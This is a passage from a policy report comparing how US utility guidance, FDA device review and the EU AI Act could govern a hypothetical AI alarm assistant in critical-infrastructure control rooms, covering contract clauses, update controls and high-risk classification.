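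The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards and guidance for the US government and industry, is working on a document a utility could use in that negotiation. NIST already has a general AI Risk Management Framework. In April 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) proposed a version for critical infrastructure, known as a profile. The profile would point operators to specific practices and help them pass their requirements on to developers and suppliers. One of its examples, a diagnostic tool that uses an AI bill of materials to give traceable reasons for its recommendations, resembles the alarm assistant. Another is a monitoring system that detects when conditions have moved outside those in which it was verified.

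A small utility could attach the relevant parts of a finished profile to a request for bids instead of writing its own requirements. NIST's *Concept Note* page invites infrastructure companies and their suppliers to join a mailing list and comment. But NIST's programme page, updated on September 30, 2026, nearly six months after the concept note, mentions no draft. Guidance is quicker to write than a rule, but it can still lag behind products that change every month.

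According to the same page, NIST is replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its communications under an executive order of September 29. That is probably why FERC's auditors, reporting two weeks later, used "super intelligence" for ordinary chat assistants.

On December 1, 2026, the Department of Energy also published a voluntary cloud security profile for the energy sector. Ampyx Cyber's *DOE Cloud Cybersecurity Profile* (2026) notes that the profile names the CIP standards only once. The profile may help a utility ask better questions about version B, but it does not solve the problem of CIP compliance.

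Ofgem's good practices for AI are not binding, but British energy companies hold licences with enforceable conditions, and Ofgem considers that existing framework suitable for AI. Ofgem assumes that nobody can fully test or explain an AI system, so much of its advice concerns the equipment and people around the model. For example, a company might compare a model's output with that of a conventional system or a digital twin, which is a simulation of the real equipment.

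Ofgem also gives companies a chance to try things out with the regulator, while an American cooperative following CISA's advice has to judge its own work. Companies can bring difficult cases to Ofgem's AI Reg Lab, and Ofgem has proposed a 12-month pilot of a technical sandbox where they could test a system under its oversight before using it live. A British company could learn what Ofgem thinks of an alarm assistant before signing the contract.

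### A bright line for generative AI

*AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure*, a paper by suppliers, proposes a firmer limit. In the most critical control systems, generative AI should never act alone, and a human "command broker" should make the final decision. The paper's reason is that generative models can respond differently to similar inputs, so engineers can't prove in advance how they will behave. It argues that other machine learning can be deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output, and that engineers can test it. The table applies this proposal to NERC's impact ratings.

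| Impact rating | Generative AI | Other machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| High | Advises, and a person decides | May act without a person |
| Medium | Advises, and a person decides | May act without a person |
| Low | May take limited actions without a person | May act without a person |

The suppliers draw the line between high and medium impact, but a person decides at both levels, so in practice the treatment of generative AI changes only at low impact. The alarm assistant would be acceptable at every level because it only advises. The limit would matter if the vendor added a feature that let the assistant restore supply by itself.

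A fixed limit like this could stop a gradual loss of control. The briefing describes a hypothetical future in which operators find AI tools helpful, come to depend on them, and eventually let them operate breakers because they seem faster and less prone to error than people. Each step might look reasonable to the utility taking it. A limit set in advance still applies when operators have come to trust the product after two good years.

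The distinction between generative and other AI is less convincing. A deterministic model can give the same wrong answer every time, and one that keeps learning in service may no longer be the model that engineers tested. In the briefing's own fictional example, an operator sets the load limit for an electric-vehicle charging station on the advice of an AI assistant, which relies on a conventional machine-learning forecast. The forecast is wrong, and the power line supplying the station overloads and disconnects. The bright line wouldn't have prevented this failure, because the faulty model wasn't generative and a person made the decision.

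In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) suggest instead grading AI by the task it performs. They outline four modes of human oversight and assign them according to the task's complexity, its risk and the severity of the consequences. They also argue that AI built for statistically predictable conditions struggles with cascading failures, which is a reason for caution with any model trained mostly on data from normal operations.

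### What a contract can require

A contract makes a recommendation binding, at least on the vendor that signs it. CIP-013 already requires grid companies to address some security topics in their purchasing, but any utility could go further in five areas.

Disclosure is the simplest contract term. The vendor names the foundation model and its version, says where it runs, and promises to update this information if it changes. But the vendor can disclose only what it knows, and the model's developer isn't a party to the contract. The utility can ask the vendor to obtain matching promises from the developer, but a vendor that buys access to a popular model on standard terms may have little influence over those terms.

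A notice clause would require the vendor to announce a new model, say, 30 days ahead and describe what changed. The notice is most useful if the utility can use that time to run old alarms through the new version. The contract should define a change broadly enough to include new weights delivered as a data file, a new instruction that alters how the model answers, and the developer's replacement of the model.

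A right to refuse updates needs careful wording, because a utility that refuses a whole package may also refuse a security fix. The contract could require the vendor to deliver security fixes separately from model changes, which would also ease the conflict with CIP-007 for a grid company. The vendor would have to promise to support the old model for a fixed period, and with version B it could do so only while the developer still offered that model.

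Audit rights let the utility check whether the vendor kept its promises. CISA recommends including them in cloud contracts, along with terms on data protection, access and incident response. Without logs or an audit, a utility might never discover that the vendor had replaced the model. Liability terms determine who pays when something goes wrong. Stewart and colleagues warn that it may be unclear whether the manufacturer, the AI vendor, the utility or the operator is liable if an AI device causes a grid event. A contract can settle the question between the utility and its vendor, but it can't transfer the utility's regulatory duties to anyone else.

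A utility can also make payment depend on a trial. Stewart and colleagues recommend running a new tool for some months alongside operators who don't act on its advice. They suggest moving towards automation only once the tool meets clear criteria, such as 99% of its recommendations proving correct. For an alarm assistant, that figure could mislead if the trial had no storms, so the contract should also require the assistant to handle recorded alarms from past emergencies.

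### Which clauses a small utility could get

Suppose a rural electric cooperative with 20,000 customers wants the alarm assistant. It has no lawyer who specialises in software and would be one of the vendor's smallest customers, so it would have little bargaining power. Its chances of getting the same term probably depend on whether the vendor can offer it cheaply to everyone.

| Clause | Likely result for the cooperative |
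|---|---|
| Name of the model, where it runs, and an SBOM | Likely, because the vendor can prepare one answer for all customers |
| No use of the cooperative's logs to train models for others | Likely if the vendor already offers this as a setting |
| Notice of planned model changes | Likely for the vendor's own schedule, less so for changes by the developer |
| Notice that the assistant gives bad advice | Uncertain, because the vendor may not want to admit faults in writing |
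| Right to refuse a new model | Realistic with version A; difficult with version B, where the vendor would have to keep an old model running for one customer |
| Audit | A copy of an independent auditor's report, but probably not a visit by the cooperative's own staff |
| Liability for an outage | Unlikely beyond a low cap |

Software contracts often cap the vendor's liability at the fees the customer has paid. If the cooperative pays $50,000 a year and a bad suggestion contributes to an outage that costs it $1 million, it could recover at most 5% of the loss under a cap of one year's fees. The cooperative should probably use its bargaining power to secure notice and the right to refuse updates before it negotiates compensation, because those terms could prevent the outage.

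A cooperative could also buy jointly with others. Fifty cooperatives asking for the same clauses would be worth more to a vendor than one, and they could split the cost of a lawyer. Another option is to buy from a fellow cooperative, which may understand its needs better. Dairyland, for example, offers its VoltWrite platform to other cooperatives. Neither option helps much if the product's developer won't disclose its training data to anyone.

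### The objection that guidance binds only the willing

CISA states that its guidance is voluntary. Utilities don't have to report whether they follow it, so uptake is hard to measure. The indirect evidence is discouraging. About half of the respondents to AWWA's survey had no policy on generative AI, and a utility without a policy is unlikely to have negotiated detailed contract clauses about AI models.

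Earlier voluntary programmes are better evidence. In July 2026, attackers got into water equipment that still had the manufacturer's password, more than three years after EPA first published its voluntary checklist. Changing a password is far easier than negotiating a right to refuse model updates, so if many utilities hadn't changed their passwords, it's hard to believe that most will negotiate that right.

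Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) find in *Load-Bearing*, published exactly a year after the joint guidance, that few guardrails have emerged and that AI adoption is outpacing safeguards. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, exposing themselves to cyber threats they still struggle with. They also think the time for easy corrections is limited, because changing course becomes harder once AI is part of essential operations. That weakens the case for waiting to see whether guidance works.

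Not all suppliers want to avoid regulation, either. The bright-line proposal calls for regulators to write it into their rules, and argues that the lack of regulatory guidance makes companies hesitate to invest. A vendor that separates security fixes from model changes has higher costs than one that doesn't, and may lose sales to it unless every buyer asks for that separation.

The main reply to all this is that guidance can become an expectation. In 2026, for example, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, gave its examiners a framework for judging how banks use AI, covering vendor risk, testing and performance monitoring (OCC (2026)). Banks have a strong reason to prepare for questions they know examiners will ask, even where no separate rule requires an answer.

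FERC's auditors already recommend practices that the CIP standards don't require, and they could do the same with the joint guidance, though they can't penalise a utility for declining. Insurers might have more influence. Many already ask applicants about multi-factor authentication, and they could also ask whether a utility can refuse a model update, then charge more if it can't. A court could treat published guidance as evidence of what a careful utility would have done, but only after something had gone wrong.

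These pressures work only if someone asks the questions. A large transmission company has auditors, insurers and shareholders to ask them, but a water system serving 2,000 people falls below the threshold for EPA's self-assessment, and its insurer may never ask about AI. Such a small system would also be the buyer least likely to get the contract clauses on its own.

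## Health regulators: evidence before sale and agreed limits on updates

A rural cooperative has little power to make a vendor prove that its alarm assistant works. A small hospital buying software that finds strokes on brain scans has no more bargaining power, but it needs less because the vendor must first satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which can keep the product off the market.

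### Why the FDA wants proof first

In 1976, Congress gave the FDA the power to review medical devices before sale, after the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, had injured thousands of women. The Shield's maker hadn't needed to show any regulator that the device was safe. Software counts as a medical device, with some exceptions, if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease.

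Buyers often can't discover a bad product by using it. Suppose a stroke detector misses 10% of strokes, although its maker claims 5%. A hospital that treats 40 stroke patients a year would expect four misses instead of two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A study of 4,000 stroke patients would expose the problem, with about 400 misses instead of 200. The problem is worse for the alarm assistant, since a cooperative may go a whole year without a major storm.

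A single review also spares every buyer from repeating the work. Every competing maker has to pay for a study, so a company that does a careful one doesn't lose sales to one that skips it. A maker has the strongest reason to do the study before it has sold anything, because once hospitals depend on the product, new evidence is more likely to hurt the maker than help it.

Requiring evidence before sale delays patients' access to useful tools, but it hasn't stopped AI products from reaching hospitals. The FDA's public list included 1,614 AI-enabled devices in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026).

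### How a device reaches the market

The highest-risk devices need premarket approval from the FDA. The maker must show, usually with clinical trials, that the device itself is reasonably safe and effective. A new kind of device with lower risk can go through a process called De Novo. Most others use the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any differences in technology must not raise new kinds of safety question.

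*FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*, from FDA Law Blog, reports that 96% of the 1,247 products then on FDA's list of AI devices had come through 510(k), and it dates the earliest entries to 1995. For most AI products, then, proof before sale means showing that the product is about as good as an older one. This is a lower bar than the phrase suggests, although makers generally submit test results as well.

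The tests depend on cases the model has never seen. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) distinguishes these test data from training data, which set the model's weights, and tuning data, which the maker uses to choose between versions. Test data should represent the patients who will use the device, by age, sex, ethnicity and severity of disease, and should generally come from different hospitals than the training data. Otherwise, a model could pass by recognizing features of one hospital's scanner instead of the signs of a stroke.

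These are recommendations, and a maker may use another method if it meets the legal standard. The FDA sees much more of the evidence than hospitals do. When it added 211 AI devices to the list in July 2025, it released summaries but omitted most of what the applicants had submitted, as Carey reports in *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update*. In a 2025 *npj Digital Medicine* review of about 1,000 such summaries, fewer than one in ten gave the source of the training data.

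### Security as a condition of sale

In December 2022 Congress added section 524B to the main law on medical devices. It covers any device that contains software, can connect to the internet and has features an attacker could exploit. The maker must submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale, along with a software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists the software's components. It must also release patches and have processes that keep the device reasonably secure.

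NERC's patching rule gives a utility 35 days to install a security patch or make a plan to mitigate the vulnerability, but the CIP standards don't require vendors to write patches. Section 524B requires medical device makers to release patches for known vulnerabilities on a regular cycle and for critical ones as soon as possible.

The FDA can refuse to accept an application that lacks this material, under a policy it began applying in October 2023, according to Medical Device Network's *FDA could intensify focus on medtech cybersecurity in 2026*. The security consultancy Blue Goat Cyber notes that the power to refuse comes from elsewhere in the law. Either way, the maker can't sell the device until it supplies the missing material. US utility regulators have no such power over vendors.

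FDA guidance from February 2026 covers what a software bill of materials (SBOM) should contain. Blue Goat Cyber's *FDA finalizes 2026 premarket cybersecurity guidance* (2026) describes the SBOM as a list of each component, its version and its supplier, with no entries left "TBD". Other evidence, such as an assessment of device-specific vulnerabilities, is only recommended.

An SBOM lists software, so it could include the program that runs a model but not the model's developer or training data. An AI bill of materials would add those. The utility might have a complete SBOM for the alarm assistant and still not know whose model it was using.

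### The predetermined change control plan

Ordinarily a maker must apply again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. That rule suits a hip implant better than a model its maker wants to retrain every few months. In 2019 the FDA proposed letting makers submit a predetermined change control plan with the device, and Congress wrote this into law in the same 2022 act that created section 524B. If the FDA authorises both, the maker can carry out the changes in the plan without a new application.

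The FDA issued the current edition of its guidance on these plans in August 2025. It keeps the three parts of the December 2024 edition: a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment.

In the description, the maker lists each change it intends to make and the performance the device should have afterwards. A general promise to improve the model is not enough. A broader FDA draft, covering all kinds of devices, asks for "only a few, specific modifications", according to King & Spalding's *Predetermined Change Control Plans (PCCPs) for Medical Devices*. The FDA Group, a consultancy, lists changes that don't belong in a plan under that draft, including fixes for safety problems or recalls and the addition of new patient groups.

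The protocol sets out how the maker will collect data for each change, retrain the model, test the result and deliver the update. It also fixes the pass mark in advance, so the maker can't lower it to release a retrained model that falls short. When a maker plans several changes, the FDA recommends a table that matches each one to its tests, as Ropes & Gray's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024) explains.

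The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests will control the risks. It should cover the changes both individually and together, because two updates that are harmless alone can cause problems when combined.

The plan becomes part of the authorised device. Before releasing an update, the maker checks whether the plan lists the change and whether it has followed the protocol. If so, it records the analysis and releases the update. A significant change outside the plan probably needs a new application. Departing from the plan generally makes the device legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA can then seize it or ask a court to stop its sale. If the FDA and the maker can't agree on a plan, the FDA may still authorise the device without one.

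The FDA illustrated the idea in 2019 with a hypothetical alarm for intensive-care patients, similar to the alarm assistant. The software monitors heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its maker could plan to retrain it on new data to reduce false alarms without missing more emergencies. If the retrained model could also predict instability 15 minutes ahead, the maker couldn't add that claim under the plan, because doctors would use a prediction differently from an alarm.

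Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020 through the De Novo route, has an agreed plan for updates. The software shows the person holding an ultrasound probe how to move it to get a usable picture of the heart. In one of the two studies behind the application, eight nurses who weren't ultrasound experts used it to scan patients, and five cardiologists judged the quality of the pictures. The authorisation covers standard views of the heart in adults. A planned update could improve the guidance for those views, but a version for children would add a new group of patients and almost certainly need a new application.

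Hospitals get less from a plan than the FDA does, because the maker and the FDA agree on it without the hospital's involvement. The FDA doesn't test each update before release, so it relies on the maker's records and its power to inspect them. But the guidance recommends that the maker tell users on the label that the device has a plan, and describe the changes made, the data behind them and the device's current performance. A utility would have to negotiate for a similar description.

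### What happened after clearance

Recalls are one measure of how well the review works. Researchers reported in JAMA Health Forum in 2025 that 60 of 950 authorised AI devices, about 6%, accounted for 182 recalls, and that around 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Such early recalls suggest that the testing missed problems that ordinary use exposed quickly. But recalls also depend on someone noticing and reporting a fault, so a device with no recalls may be good or may have had few careful users.

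Independent tests in hospitals provide more direct evidence. Radiologists at the University of Wisconsin ran an Aidoc product on 3,605 emergency head scans. It found 92% of the brain bleeds, and about 19% of the scans it flagged had no bleed. That makes it useful to a radiologist with a long queue, but not reliable enough to use alone. The test covered one product at one hospital, so it doesn't show how well other products work.

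The FDA's experience is also narrow. About 76% of the listed devices are in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). Radiology tools are unusually easy to test because hospitals have archives of millions of scans and specialists can agree on what most of them show. There are far fewer examples of storm alarms to test against.

The Medical Futurist reports that, as of September 2026, the FDA had authorised no device that uses generative AI or a large language model. The alarm assistant probably runs on that kind of model. The FDA has reviewed AI devices for three decades and can offer a method for testing the assistant, but it has no example of a similar product that passed.

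### Predictive tools the FDA doesn't review

Many of the predictive tools in hospitals' record software fall outside the FDA's device review. Sepsis alerts, for example, scan patients' records for signs of a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers tested a widely used sepsis alert from Epic, a maker of record software, on 27,697 patients. It missed 67% of those with sepsis, even though it sent alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients.

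A separate federal office, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), tried to deal with such tools through disclosure. Its certification programme for record software is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool has had to give users 31 "source attributes", including who built and paid for the tool, the data it learned from, how the developer tested it and how well it performs. The developer also has to manage the tool's risks.

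No American rule for control rooms goes as far. If a utility had the equivalent for its alarm assistant, it could answer many of its questions about provenance and training data by opening a page in the software, provided the vendor knew the answers.

ONC has now repealed the requirement in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a final rule released on October 26, 2026. The rule removes both the source attributes and the risk-management duty as of December 28. It also ends the developer's duty to keep the information current, as Pennic (2026) explains in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. ONC had proposed dropping 34 of its 60 certification criteria and in the end dropped 14, but it kept the repeal of the AI disclosures.

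A utility regulator that required similar disclosures would meet the same objections. ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the disclosures while treating patients, and an operator facing several hundred alarms wouldn't stop to read about training data either. ONC also argued that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. It considered the safety of algorithms a matter for the FDA and for federal rules against discrimination, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026).

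Most of the public comments opposed the repeal, and some answered this point directly. The main readers of the disclosures were the people who choose, buy and check the software before clinicians use it to treat patients. The objection about cost is harder to answer. ONC estimates that the whole rule, not just its AI provisions, will save $1.55 billion. Hospitals that still want the information will have to ask for it in their contracts, as utilities do.

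Nonalgorithmic contrasts the repeal with a Medicare pilot in which AI vendors assess requests for treatment in six states. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. Outsiders know this only because Medicare kept the records and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued to get them. A utility could similarly count the AI suggestions its operators reject, which would cost little and give it evidence to show the vendor.

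### Which parts would suit the alarm assistant

A medical device has a stated use, a single national regulator and a maker responsible for everything in it. The alarm assistant combines one company's model with another company's software and the utility's own logs. Its vendor can keep adding features, and a different agency oversees each sector where it might be sold.

The number of companies involved is probably the easiest of these problems. The FDA holds the company that sells a device responsible for the parts it buys from other companies, and a law could treat the alarm vendor the same way. A harder problem is that the vendor trains the assistant separately on each customer's logs, so 40 customers have 40 different models. Under the FDA's guidance on change plans, a device may adapt to each hospital if the maker tests the method of adapting it. The alarm vendor could test its own method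 by tuning the model for ten utilities and reporting the worst result along with the average.

Finding enough test cases would be much harder. If the vendor has good recordings of ten severe storms, an assistant that gets one storm in four wrong would still identify the right cause in all ten about 6% of the time. Vendors could add simulated storms, but those would contain only the failures that someone thought to simulate. Recordings of common faults, such as a single pump trip, should be plentiful.

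| FDA practice | Equivalent for the alarm assistant | Who could require it now |
|---|---|---|
| Test data from other sites | Replay storms from utilities whose logs the vendor never used | The buyer, by contract |
| Closed list of changes | Allow retraining on new logs, but not a new foundation model or control of breakers | The buyer; a pipeline operator could also write it into its TSA plan |
| Pass mark set in advance | Release an update only if it finds the true cause often enough | The buyer |
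| Description of each change | State what changed, the data used and the latest test results | The buyer |
| SBOM and patches from the maker | The same duties for the vendor | The buyer, as CISA recommends for SBOMs |
| Refusal of an inadequate product | None | No federal utility regulator |

The pass mark for updates should be set against a fixed version. If each monthly update could be half a percentage point worse than the one before, an assistant that started at 95% accuracy could fall to 89% in a year without failing a test. The FDA deals with a related problem in its 510(k) route. When a new device relies on a predicate that has a change plan, the maker must compare the new device with the predicate as the FDA authorised it, before any changes under the plan. A utility could keep the test results from the version it first accepted and compare every later version with them.

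Most of these practices would work with version A or version B. With version B, though, the utility would need the vendor to run the tests or provide access to the new model before the switch.

The power to refuse a product is the part of health regulation that a contract can't reproduce. State health departments and other state water regulators come closest to having this power because they can withhold approval from a treatment plant, but they review the utility's plant, not the vendor's product. A new federal reviewer for utility software would need an act of Congress and staff who understand both trained models and power systems. In the meantime, a national laboratory could run the storm recordings through each vendor's assistant and publish the results. Vendors could decline to take part, but a cooperative with 20,000 customers would at least know which ones had declined.

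## The European Union and Montana: laws written for AI in critical infrastructure

The FDA can demand evidence from the maker of an AI tool only if the tool is a medical device. The European Union's AI Act, published in July 2024, places duties on makers in many fields, including the supply of electricity, gas and water. It covers only some control-room tools, and its main duties won't apply to them until December 2027. Montana passed a much shorter law in 2025 that requires some operators of critical infrastructure to have a written policy.

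### The case for a separate law

In every sector, American rules for control rooms rarely require anyone to identify a model or test each new version. Each regulator could amend its own rules, but it would first have to notice the problem, hire people who understand trained models and spend years drafting. A single AI law could close the gap for all sectors, which suits a market where one vendor may sell the same assistant to a grid company, a gas pipeline and a city water department.

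Trained models also fail in ways that rules for ordinary software weren't designed to cover. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, lists bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, vulnerability to attack and a lack of transparency. NERC wrote its CIP standards to deal with attacks, and they hardly address the other problems. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, calls existing legislation "insufficient" for AI, partly because people often can't find out why a system reached a decision. Its examples are people turned down for jobs or public benefits, but an operator who can't tell why the assistant put an overload last has much the same problem.

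The best reason for such a law is probably that buyers like rural cooperatives have little bargaining power. A cooperative's contract binds only the vendor, and only to terms the vendor will accept, while a law can also bind the company that trained the underlying model.

The argument against AI-specific rules, set out earlier for the grid, is that a badly written alarm filter can hide a critical alarm as easily as a neural network can. The AI Act only partly addresses this problem. Most of its duties depend on how AI is used, so an office chatbot and a control-room tool are treated differently. But a filter made of simple hand-written rules generally doesn't count as AI under the Act, even if it does the same job as an AI filter.

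### Which utility tools are high-risk

The Act classifies its strictly regulated uses as "high-risk" and lists many of them in Annex III. Point 2 of that list covers AI systems intended as safety components in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

A tool is a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure may endanger them. The July amendment excludes tools used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, efficiency, convenience and the like, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

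The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, give examples for each kind of utility.

| Supply | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Detecting anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution, stability or shutdown; cameras and radar that protect a site | Demand forecasts; warnings of likely outages sent to the control centre; checks on meter installation |
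| Water | A pressure sensor; predicting sewage overflows that affect drinking water | No example |
| Gas | No example | Predicting when a pipeline needs maintenance, if separate safety systems keep working |
| Heating | No example | Patrol robots that can detect a fault but not act on it |

The examples are hard to reconcile. The Commission's general criteria include tools that detect dangerous conditions, or a need for maintenance if skipping it could directly lead to physical harm. Yet the Commission excludes the patrol robot because it only detects, and the gas tool because other systems provide the protection. It also excludes a forecast of grid imbalances at 15-minute intervals, although it acknowledges that a faulty one could affect grid stability. NERC's standards might well cover a tool that fed a bad number into real-time dispatch.

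The gas category excludes oil pipelines. A European equivalent of Colonial Pipeline could therefore install an AI tool to control its pumps without coming under point 2. Tools in the nuclear part of a power station are also excluded, because other EU law covers nuclear safety.

The Commission also reads the Act as making a tool high-risk only if a national government has identified the utility using it as critical under a separate EU directive on resilience. A vendor may not know which of its customers have been identified, and utilities don't have to say. The Commission suggests that a vendor could build to the high-risk standard anyway, or that a utility could require compliance with the Act in its purchase contract without explaining why. A small water company that hasn't been identified can ask for the same clause, but it will have no more bargaining power than its American counterpart.

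The Act excludes tools used only for cybersecurity because its drafters distinguished protecting the physical system from protecting its computers. A program that looks for intruders on a grid company's network may prevent a blackout, but only indirectly, and if it fails, the breakers and relays still work. The Commission's example is a monitor that runs independently of the systems controlling the grid. The exclusion makes less sense for an AI agent that can block commands on the control network, like the ones Vanderbilt researchers hope to train for water systems, because it could cause physical harm by wrongly stopping an operator from closing a valve.

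### Whether the alarm assistant would count

If a transmission company that its government has identified as critical buys the alarm assistant, two similar electricity examples from the Commission support opposite conclusions about whether the tool is high-risk. Under one, it would be high-risk because it looks for patterns in grid data and supports decisions about critical functions. Under the other, it would be excluded because it warns the control centre and leaves the operator to act, and the Commission says such a tool "only enriches the decision-making options".

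The Commission adds that a false warning from the excluded tool wouldn't cause an outage. That reasoning applies less well to the assistant, because it also recommends a remedy, and a bad remedy could cause another failure.

The raw alarm list helps the vendor's case because the Commission would consider whether a backup could prevent the harm. NERC's definition disregards redundancy among the affected facilities, so the same assistant in the same kind of control room could be a protected system in Ohio but unregulated in Austria.

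The vendor can also influence the answer, because it defines the product's intended purpose. "Sorts alarms for easier reading" sounds like user assistance, while "stops operators missing dangerous overloads" sounds like a safety function. The test of what happens when the tool fails is harder for a vendor to avoid because it doesn't depend on marketing.

Judging by the draft examples, the assistant probably falls just outside the category at a power company. The case for inclusion is stronger on a gas pipeline, where a wrong suggestion could send gas into a ruptured pipe, and stronger still for a water tool that sets chemical doses without waiting for an operator. The guidelines can't settle the matter. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), which cover the general principles, they aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of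 Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They also came out two months before the amended definition.

A tool on the Annex III list can be exempt from the duties if its maker concludes that it poses no significant risk, for example because it only prepares material for a person's decision. The maker must write down its reasoning before selling the tool, and the authorities can ask to see that record.

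### What the maker of a high-risk tool must do

If the assistant did count, the vendor would have to meet these requirements before selling it.

| Article | Duty | Effect on the alarm assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 10, data | Use training, validation and test data that are relevant, representative and as free of errors as possible | The vendor must examine the alarm logs, including operators' past mistakes |
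| 11, documentation | Describe the system, its versions, the origin of its data and any pre-trained parts from other companies | The file must account for the foundation model |
| 12, logging | Make the system record events automatically | Investigators could see what it suggested during a storm |
| 14, human oversight | Let people understand its limits, override it and stop it | Operators must be able to go back to the plain alarm list |
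| 15, accuracy and security | State the accuracy in the instructions, and guard against poisoned data and tampered components | The buyer gets a figure to hold the vendor to |
| 43, reassessment | Assess the system again after a substantial change | A new foundation model would probably require it |

Together these duties address provenance, training data and updates, which no American rule for control rooms does. But the technical documentation is for the authorities, and the utility receives only instructions for use, which must include the tool's accuracy and known limitations. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no minimum, and the maker is the first to judge what is appropriate.

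The vendor can't examine the developer's general training text, so the Act requires disclosures from the developer. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of their training content, and most must also give technical information to companies that build on their models. These duties apply even if the finished tool isn't high-risk, so the assistant's vendor could benefit from them now.

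When the tool is high-risk, the maker and the supplier of its model must also agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the maker needs to comply. The July amendment lets authorities fine a company that breaches this duty. The duty exempts free and open-source components but not general-purpose models, so the developer of a freely downloadable model would apparently need an agreement with every company that put it in a high-risk product, which seems impractical.

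If a utility connects an ordinary chat assistant to its alarms and gives it a safety role, the Act treats the utility as the system's maker, or provider, with all the duties in the table, even if the utility didn't intend to become one. The company that supplied the assistant must then provide documentation, explain known failures and allow targeted access for testing, unless it clearly specified that its product wasn't to be turned into a high-risk system. Suppliers will probably include that restriction in their terms.

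A change requires reassessment if the maker didn't plan for it in the original assessment and it affects either compliance or the tool's purpose. A vendor could plan monthly retraining on new logs in advance and avoid repeating the assessment every month. Letting the assistant operate breakers would change its purpose. This resembles the FDA's change plans, except that no regulator has to approve the planned changes.

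### Who checks

The maker of a tool in the critical-infrastructure category checks its own quality system and documentation against the Act's requirements, signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, currently involve outside assessors.

National authorities supervise AI tools once they are on the market. The Commission's AI Office generally supervises tools whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model, but the Act leaves those used in critical infrastructure to national authorities. These authorities can demand the documentation, order a tool off the market and fine a maker up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover for breaching its duties. It is unclear whether they will have staff who can interpret a model's test results. The EU gave the late creation of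 these authorities as one of its reasons for postponing the rules.

Makers must also monitor their tools after sale and report serious incidents. If an AI system causes a serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure, they must report it within two days. This rule covers incidents caused by a tool's bad advice, while American incident rules for pipelines and water mostly concern attacks.

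### When the duties apply

The high-risk rules were due to apply on August 2, 2026, but the amending regulation, which took effect on July 27, moved the date to December 2, 2027 for everything in Annex III. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is August 2, 2028.

The EU also cited missing technical standards as a reason. A company that follows an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act, so standards turn a phrase like "appropriate accuracy" into something an engineer can test. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The first standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, came out that month, and the others were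 still in development.

The duties apply to tools already on the market only if their design changes significantly after December 2, 2027. The amendment applies this exemption by type and model, so a vendor that lawfully sells one copy before that date can keep selling identical copies for years without meeting the new requirements.

That creates an awkward choice for a vendor that updates its assistant every month. It could freeze the design and stay exempt, which would protect customers from surprise changes but deny them improvements. Or it could keep updating and argue that no single change was significant. Replacing the foundation model would almost certainly be significant and retraining on last month's logs probably wouldn't be, but a year of small changes is harder to classify. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, regardless of age, and this deadline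 may apply to tools sold to some municipal utilities.

Companies that use any AI tool in a European control room, high-risk or not, must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. Since the July amendment, they no longer have to ensure any particular level of knowledge.

### What EU cybersecurity law adds

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to most products that contain software and connect to other devices or networks. Since September 2026, makers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. From December 2027, they must also fix vulnerabilities throughout a product's support period, keep a software bill of materials and, where technically feasible, deliver security fixes separately from other updates. Separate security fixes would solve the bundling problem for version A of the alarm assistant. The law may only partly cover version B, because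 it covers a vendor's servers mainly where a product needs them to work. A high-risk AI tool that meets this law's security requirements also satisfies the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

The EU's 2024 cybersecurity code for cross-border electricity flows is closer to NERC's standards. It requires companies important to those flows to assess their risks, apply minimum security controls, including controls on their suppliers, and report attacks. It has no separate requirements for AI models.

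### Objections to the European approach

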